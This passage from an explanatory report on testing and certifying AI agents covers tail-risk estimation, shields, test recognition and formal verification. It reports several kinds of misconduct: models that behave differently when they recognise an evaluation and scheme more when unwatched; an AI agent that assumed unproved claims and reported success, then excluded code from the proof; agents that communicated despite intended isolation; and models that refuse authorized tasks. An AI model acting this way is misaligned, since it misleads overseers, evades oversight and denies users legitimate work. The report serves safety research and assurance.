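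The labels may also overstate the number of violations. An external message is labeled a violation if the agent accessed sensitive data beforehand, even if the message contains none of it. All 100 communication runs received this label, but in some of them the agent may have done what the user asked without disclosing any sensitive data.

### Harm that a single answer hides

Testers often ask a language model each question once with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This shows one of an enormous number of possible responses. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) instead add up the probability of the harmful responses.

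Bounded continuation analysis builds a tree of possible answers. At each point, it keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. The tree stops after L tokens. Another model then classifies each resulting text as harmful or not, and the analysis adds up the probabilities of the texts classified as harmful.

Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.70 and begins to comply with probability 0.25. Once it begins to comply, it continues harmfully with probability 0.80 and harmlessly with probability 0.15. At each step, other continuations share the remaining 0.05. Greedy decoding produces a refusal, but the tree of possible outputs also contains harmful compliance, with probability 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

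The tree omits the rare openings and the rare continuations after compliance, which together have a probability of 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Kapoor and colleagues treat these branches as leading to an "unknown" state. They could all be harmful or all be harmless, so the true probability of harm is between 0.20 and about 0.26. Treating the omitted branches as safe would mean reporting the lower bound of 0.20 as the estimate, without justification.

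If the tokens kept at every point have a combined probability of at least α, the tree covers at least αᴸ of the total probability. With the experiments' settings of α = 0.99 and L = 8, this is about 92%. But Kapoor and colleagues also set k = 2, so wherever the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below 0.99, this guarantee does not apply and the omitted share can be much larger.

In one test, four small open models refused all 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. The harmful probability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The omitted branches could easily account for the difference between 0.002 and 0.004, so these figures don't show that Llama is safer than Qwen. If the judge is right, Mistral's 0.211 is clearly a problem whatever the omitted branches contain.

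As a check, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of 540 prompts per model. Prompts with a higher calculated probability tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to where testers should look. But the tree covers only eight tokens, or a few words, so it misses harm that appears later in an answer.

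Repeated sampling reveals the same problem without a tree. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B looked no safer than Llama with one greedy answer per request, but safer with 10,000 sampled answers.

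### Searching for failures and measuring their frequency

To refute the strict claim, testers should search for inputs that make the agent fail, a practice called red teaming, rather than sample at random. One such input is enough. But the share of these inputs that cause failures doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. If testers find 50 failures among 1,000 inputs that they chose for being dangerous, the failure rate in use could be far below 5%.

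Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can mislead in two ways. It can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss failures because it searches the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck. If the claim is that F can't be reached, only the second is an error, because even a rare failure refutes that claim.

Importance sampling both searches for harmful answers and estimates how often they occur. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/2,000,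 the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the real model would probably have included no harmful ones.

This estimate applies to one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures across many prompts in stages. The method samples prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst results, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, and half of the final prompts cross the failure threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 0.0005. The method needed as few as 200 model answers.

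The result depends on how Eshra and colleagues choose the original prompts, which they generate from random points in another model's representation of words. They warn that the probabilities can be used to compare models under fixed conditions, but not to estimate failure rates in use. They measured only excessively long and repetitive answers, so the method still needs testing on more serious harms.

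### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that appear only when a model receives many more queries than it did in testing. For each test query, they estimate the probability that a single answer shows the harmful behavior. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

If p is the probability for the worst of n queries, their method assumes that −ln(−ln p) increases in a straight line with ln n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is 0.8:

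| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | Forecast |

In one experiment, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 34% of forecasts of the worst query were too low. An error of a factor of ten may be acceptable for deciding where to investigate, but it is large for an operator whose limit is one in a million.

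The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The straight line cannot predict a failure with a separate cause, such as a trigger phrase unlike any test query.

Developers can check forecasts against what happens after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast a new model's behavior by having it write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The main cause seems to have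 been a difference between the simulated and real software, rather than a change in what users asked.

This method can't reliably find very rare failures either. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

### Testing the agent with its shield

A shield affects what the agent does next, so tests without the shield may not predict what happens with it. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that each propose two actions. In both, the first action has, say, a 0.1 probability of being a violation. If the first action goes ahead, the second is harmless. If a shield blocks the first action, system A still proposes a harmless second action, but system B proposes a violation half the time. The judge gives every action the same score, so the shield can't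 distinguish violations from harmless actions.

Without a shield, the two systems produce the same logs and the judge is equally accurate on both. To prevent every violation, a shield needs to block only the first action in system A but both actions in system B. It therefore blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run in A and 1.4 in B. The operator can't tell which system they have from logs of unshielded runs, however many there are, and has to run the agent with the shield to find out.

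Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent and shields that used language models as judges. Each condition had 949 runs:

| Shield | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 | 12% | 24% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 | 78% | 18% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it also stopped most other calls. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The paired runs mentioned earlier, in which 22 attacks succeeded only with the shield, used the larger judge. With the smaller judge, there were five such attacks, and the shield prevented 34 others.

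If the agent makes random choices, chance could explain why some attacks succeeded only with a shield. Testers should therefore run the unshielded agent twice and count how many results differ between the two runs.

A shield's test results can also look good because it blocks everything. This happened with all 23 of Ray's judges at the 5% target because there were too few known violations for calibration. The calibration method sets the blocking threshold at the kth lowest of the judge's scores for n known violations, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1), rounded down. Ray had 35 violations and used about half for each calibration. With n = 18, k is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. The threshold is then below every possible score, so the shield blocks every action.

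A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 known violations, even with an excellent judge. If the 5% limit applies to a 20-step run and the operator divides it equally among the steps, the method needs at least 399 known violations. A shield that blocks everything meets the target, but this provides no evidence about the judge.

### Matched tasks

An agent can avoid forbidden actions by refusing legitimate work or by being unable to do it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with four versions of each workflow, all using similar tools and steps. Two are authorized, one that looks routine and one that looks risky, and two are unauthorized, one that looks routine and one that is openly harmful. If an agent completes the authorized version that looks routine but refuses the one that looks risky, the problem is probably excessive caution rather than inability.

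Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 4,000 tasks from 1,000 workflows. Five of the results show how much a single safety score can conceal:

| Model | Authorized, looks risky: completed | Unauthorized, looks routine: handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
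| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

A test with only unauthorized tasks would give GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 the same score, although Kimi completes twice as many of the authorized tasks that look risky. SmolLM3-3B completes almost nothing, so part of its safety score probably comes from being unable to do harm. An operator who replaced it with a more capable model could lose that protection.

### When the agent recognizes the test

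Every estimate so far assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. But language models can often tell tests from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own runs came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. On a similar task in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open models rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 78% to 81% of the time.

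Models may recognize a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined its models' internal representations. Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models gave much the same benchmark answers whether or not they mentioned being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized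 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that training a model on information about evaluations may make it behave more safely in them, even if it never mentions a test. A transcript that doesn't mention testing is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

The rule of three assumes that a test run is as likely to fail as a run in ordinary use, so it is unreliable when an agent can recognize tests. If an agent fails in 1% of ordinary runs but never when it recognizes a test, three million tests without a failure would bound its failure rate in tests at one in a million, but would not bound its failure rate in ordinary use. Watching the file agent only in environment A had the same limitation.

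Mixing test-like and ordinary tasks doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when tested if testers report only the average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this by comparing two policies. One shows a behavior in every test-like situation and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half of the time in both. With equal numbers of each situation, both average 50%. In their numerical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time when it isn't being tested.

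A failure during a test shows that the model can fail under those conditions. Tests provide much weaker evidence of how often it fails, especially for behavior that a model might suppress when someone is watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Declining seems better than publishing a failure rate with a caveat.

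More realistic tests help. When Williams and colleagues started from real conversations, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in production. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. The task alone could reasonably make a model suspect a test. A worst-case bound over every policy behind a shield has an advantage for these risks because it also covers an agent that behaves well only in tests.

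### What a test report should state

Readers should be able to recalculate the bound and identify the assumptions behind it. Ray recommends a minimum standard for reports on shields, including the error rates at the threshold in use, whether the agent can tell that the shield has blocked it, and which examples the operator used for calibration. For an agent as a whole, testers should state:

- the versions of the agent, shield, judge and tools, together with E and F;
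- whether they sampled tasks from real use, wrote them or found them by searching for failures;
- the number of independent runs, the length of each run and every failure, including those of earlier versions;
- the upper bound on the failure rate, and whether it applies to a step, a run or a year;
- how many violations the judge misses and how many harmless actions it blocks;
- results for the same tasks with and without the shield;
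- how many authorized tasks the agent completes, including tasks that look risky;
- how often the agent can distinguish the tests from ordinary use, and whether its behavior differs between them.

Suppose the clinic's agent runs behind its shield for 3,000 simulated weeks without losing the vaccine stock. The upper bound on the probability of a loss is then 0.1% per week, or about 5% per year if the weeks are independent. The clinic's limit was one in a million per year, and showing by testing that the agent meets it would take about three million simulated years without a loss. The testers should therefore state that their results don't show that the agent meets the limit, and identify the certificate that does, if there is one.

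## When the proved model differs from the deployed system

Any certificate showing that the clinic's agent meets the limit is about a model of the clinic. The earlier proof that the fridge stays at or below 7°C assumed that the controller halves any deviation from 5°C at each step and that other disturbances are at most 1°C. The proof is correct whatever happens at the clinic, but it protects the vaccines only while these assumptions hold.

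### How a model can be wrong

| Error | Example at the clinic | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | The compressor ages and removes only a quarter of each deviation | Readings outside the predicted range |
| Missing channel | A cleaner unplugs the fridge to use the socket | An event that the model can't represent |
| Wrong initial conditions | The vaccines got too warm in the delivery van | Only in the van's temperature log |
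| Different software | The supplier installs a version that nobody verified | A version check |
| Change after deployment | Staff prop the door open for longer because they trust the agent | Readings that drift away from older data |

With the aging compressor, a run of worst-case disturbances takes the temperature from 5°C to 6, 6.75, 7.3, 7.7 and then 8.05°C, so the vaccines spoil at the fifth step. The proof ruled this out, and no reading before the last would alarm a nurse.

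A channel missing from the model is harder to find because the model has no variable for it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation were communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Any safety argument that assumed isolation would have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, blame many failures of complex systems on engineers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and organizations around the machine. The whole system can then fail even though every component meets its requirements.

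A model that perfectly describes how a system changes can still give wrong predictions if it has the starting state wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

The software can differ from the verified version even if nobody changes it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) notes that its proofs cover source code, while the processor runs machine code from an unverified compiler. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap for some robot controllers by extending the proof to the executable program, so only the physical environment has to be checked while the robot runs. The operator also needs evidence that the proof applies to the deployed system, which Ammann lists as an open problem.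 For software on the clinic's own server, comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the program with the one in the certificate would be enough. This doesn't work for a language model that runs on another company's servers, which is one more reason to certify the shield instead.

Deploying a system can change its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change may be weak evidence of how safe the cars will be afterward.

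### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in critical roles to come with quantitative guarantees. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or bound that others can audit. In this report's terms, the world model supplies E and the transition probabilities, the specification supplies F, and the verifier supplies the certificate.

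They consider testing alone insufficient and compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least lets people inspect those beliefs. They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only in a world predictable enough to plan in, and that people could then model that world too. This second argument is weaker because the AI system needs only one plan whose outcome it can predict, whereas the verifier has to bound the outcomes of all possible plans.

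A safety guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the probability of a model error is at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives about 90% confidence that the policy is safe. To meet the clinic's limit of one in a million per year with one step per hour, ε would have to be about one in nine billion. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a disaster, but nobody could establish an ε that small from experience.

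*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, names the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive. Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, biology and society don't come with complete sets of rules. Engineers used a formal tool to check for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

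Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating years of activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about a million times as much. A proof about a DNA synthesizer also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the model in the proof.

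Dickson says the proposal's supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification may allow a stated probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about the paper, but the objection about data remains, because someone still has to justify the probabilities.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because its author must still show that it matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why. Proving that the DNA a synthesizer makes is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider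 it a substitute for safety work. Machine learning will still outperform hand-designed software at some tasks, so people will use it and face its risks. Anyone can also turn a verified tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. Like CSER in its reply about the halting problem, Omohundro argues that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from AI-driven attacks, using software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys. An untrusted AI system could propose a design with a proof, and a simple trusted checker would accept the design only if the proof were valid. Omohundro also thinks that known physics covers everything in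 ordinary life, and that engineering fields already have usable formal models based on it.

A commenter raised a difficulty with this answer. A programmer might prove that a program resists every attack in a specified class, because the proof concerns the program's own behavior. It is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never, in some sequence, trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server, because the proof would require a model of the server that includes the bug. Omohundro's examples mostly concern a program's own behavior, while a claim that an agent can't cause harm often depends on how other systems behave too.

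### Whether a conservative bound can replace detail

The two sides disagree more about how much a safety proof needs to predict than about what science can predict. Dickson assumes that the model must be precise. Dalrymple and colleagues say it need not be complete but should over-approximate the possible effects where feasible. The fridge proof works this way, needing only a limit on how far the temperature can shift in one step, which the clinic can check with a thermometer. The proof contains no thermodynamics and can't predict tomorrow's temperature.

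A safety bound can make a system less useful. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, an engineer only has to reason about comparing strings of letters, but a new pathogen won't be on the list. A machine that makes only approved sequences would also reject new pathogens, but it would be useless to a biologist who needs a harmless sequence that nobody has approved yet.

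Another participant in the exchange with Omohundro objected that engineers seldom derive a system's behavior from fundamental physics and instead overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model well. This is a fair objection to relying on physics, but it also supports using bounds, because a bridge built to carry several times its expected load is safe without an accurate traffic forecast.

Bounds on people are much harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues would give the verifier a set of possible behaviors for each person and require safety under every behavior in the set. One commenter on the co-author's reply asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". Another called the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible". The microwave example supports their doubts, because any bound narrow enough for a reply to count as safe is a theory about the child's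 psychology that could be wrong.

A crude bound is often enough when an agent can cause harm only through a few actions that a shield controls, such as refunds or deletions. In those cases, Dickson demands more detail than necessary. When an agent could cause the harm by persuading someone, the critics are right, and nobody has shown how to build a bound that is both reliable and useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative", but their advice is close to the first case. They would put as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. They acknowledge this is difficult when a guard has to recognize other cars, because the guard then needs machine learning too.

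### Cheap proofs and expensive assumptions

The labor required used to be a strong argument against formal verification, but that argument has weakened considerably. Philipp had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 separate obligations across about 78,000 lines of code, of which a human had written a small part. For one encryption scheme, Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer worked for about six weeks on a similar program. That is a 40-fold reduction in human time, or about 20-fold including review and the time spent preparing instructions for the agents. This is a single comparison, but even a fivefold reduction would change which systems are worth verifying.

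Most of these proofs established only that the programs would not crash or misuse memory. Several defects survived:

- In an SSH program, which encrypts connections between computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with another computer, but the first encrypted message failed. No one had specified the order of the fields.
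- An encoding routine handled the smallest version of an encryption scheme correctly and the larger versions incorrectly. Published test values exposed the error.
- When an agent couldn't prove something, it told the proof tool to assume it and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) finds a similar problem in AI-written repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. In one case, the specification covered only two of the three possible outcomes of the correct behavior, so the proof passed even though the repair was wrong. The specification did rule out the original bug.

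A reader of a proof therefore needs to know what it assumes. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) grades AI-assisted proofs by which parts of the code are verified and which are trusted. The best grade is for code that is fully proved without assumptions, and the worst is for code in which most of the operations that change data are trusted without proof. The scale covers only assumptions inside the program. A proof about an agent also needs to list assumptions about the environment, such as "only this agent can edit the approval record".

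The British programme that Ammann now directs has changed course as AI has improved. Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would analyze the real-world consequences of other AI systems' behavior. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled its machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

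In a May 2026 plan, Ammann moved the £18 million for that strand to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first area of application. That use has a precedent in an American military research programme, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

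Ammann's stated reasons for starting with software are urgency and the potential for progress, but the choice also makes sense in light of the critics' argument, because a model can match a program much more closely than it can match a hospital. The plan is still meant to extend to energy grids and medical devices later, and Dickson's objections will apply in full there.

### Checking the model while the system runs

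The guarantee holds only if the model fits the deployed system. An operator can't prove that it always will, but can monitor whether it has so far. The commenter who dismissed useful bounds supports this monitoring, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That objection doesn't apply here, because monitoring checks the condition on which the guarantee depends.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for doing this with machines such as cars, trains and robots:

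1. Engineers prove that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings stays safe.
2. A theorem prover converts the model into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check quickly, and proves that meeting them is enough.
3. During operation, monitors compare sensor readings and proposed actions with these conditions.
4. If a condition fails, a fallback controller takes over and carries out an action that the engineers have already proved safe in the model.

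Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds at most 1 unit, and the controller sets the net inflow f at least every two seconds. If the current level is x, the model allows any f from −1 to (1 − x)/2, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. There are three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Before an action takes effect | f is between −1 and (1 − x)/2 |
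| Prediction | Before an action takes effect | The tank won't overflow even if the real inflow differs from f by a stated amount |
| Model | At the next reading | The level changed by f times the elapsed time, which was at most two seconds |

Suppose the level is 0.8 and the controller proposes an inflow of 0.1. The controller monitor allows this because without a leak the level would rise only to the limit of 1. But if a leaking valve can add up to 0.05 per second, the level could reach 1.1, so the prediction monitor rejects any inflow above 0.05. Without the prediction monitor, the model monitor would detect the leak only after the tank had overflowed.

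In Mitsch and Platzer's simulation of a tank, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe inflow after four seconds. A disturbance of 0.05 per second began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, two seconds later. By then the level was 0.1 higher than predicted, but still low enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

The clinic could check its fridge in the same way. From 6°C, the model predicts a next reading between 4.5 and 6.5°C. In the worst case with the aging compressor, the reading is 6.75°C, so the monitor raises the alarm at the second step, three steps before the vaccines spoil. With a milder fault, the readings might stay within the predicted ranges and the monitor would miss it. But as long as every reading is in range, the original proof still applies and the temperatures can't exceed 7°C.

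### Limits of run-time checks

Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model between readings. If the cleaner unplugs the fridge on a very hot day, the temperature might pass 8°C before the next reading, and the monitor would then report the problem too late. The fallback also has to work under the conditions that caused the alarm, and turning up the cooling has no effect when the fridge is unplugged.

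A monitor also depends on its sensors. A thermometer stuck at 5°C matches the model at every step while the vaccines get warm, so the clinic needs a second thermometer that doesn't share the first one's faults. For a software agent, the equivalent is a record that the agent can't edit, such as the file server's own log.

If a monitor's conditions are too exact, clock drift and sensor noise cause false alarms. Engineers can include the expected errors in the model, but they must then prove that the system is safe with those errors. Generating the conditions can also be difficult. Mitsch and Platzer's newer software produced controller monitors for four case studies in less than 24 seconds each, but in 2016 it didn't yet support all the equations needed for prediction monitors.

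In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) put these monitors around an agent that learns by trial and error. While the model fits, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. When the model stops fitting, their basic algorithm lets the agent choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version rewards the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. Lifting the restrictions may make sense for a car that can't simply stop. It would be a poor choice for the file agent, because an attacker could trigger it by causing something unexpected. The agent should halt after an unexpected observation wherever stopping is safe.

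Many of an agent's actions are also more abrupt than a rising water level. If the model includes a backup that doesn't exist, a check after the deletion comes too late. The statistical test of the Markov assumption also comes too late, because it needs many past outcomes. An operator can instead run a harmless test just before relying on the model. For example, the server can delete and restore a dummy file before the agent deletes a real one. This doesn't prove that the real file is in the backup, so the server should check for that file as well.

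Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision. Widening the tolerance can stop the alarms, but the proof may no longer hold. If the fridge's readings show disturbances of up to 1.3°C, the clinic can use that limit and prove a new maximum of 7.6°C. If the disturbances reach 1.6°C, the calculated maximum is 8.2°C, which is too high, so the clinic needs a better fridge.
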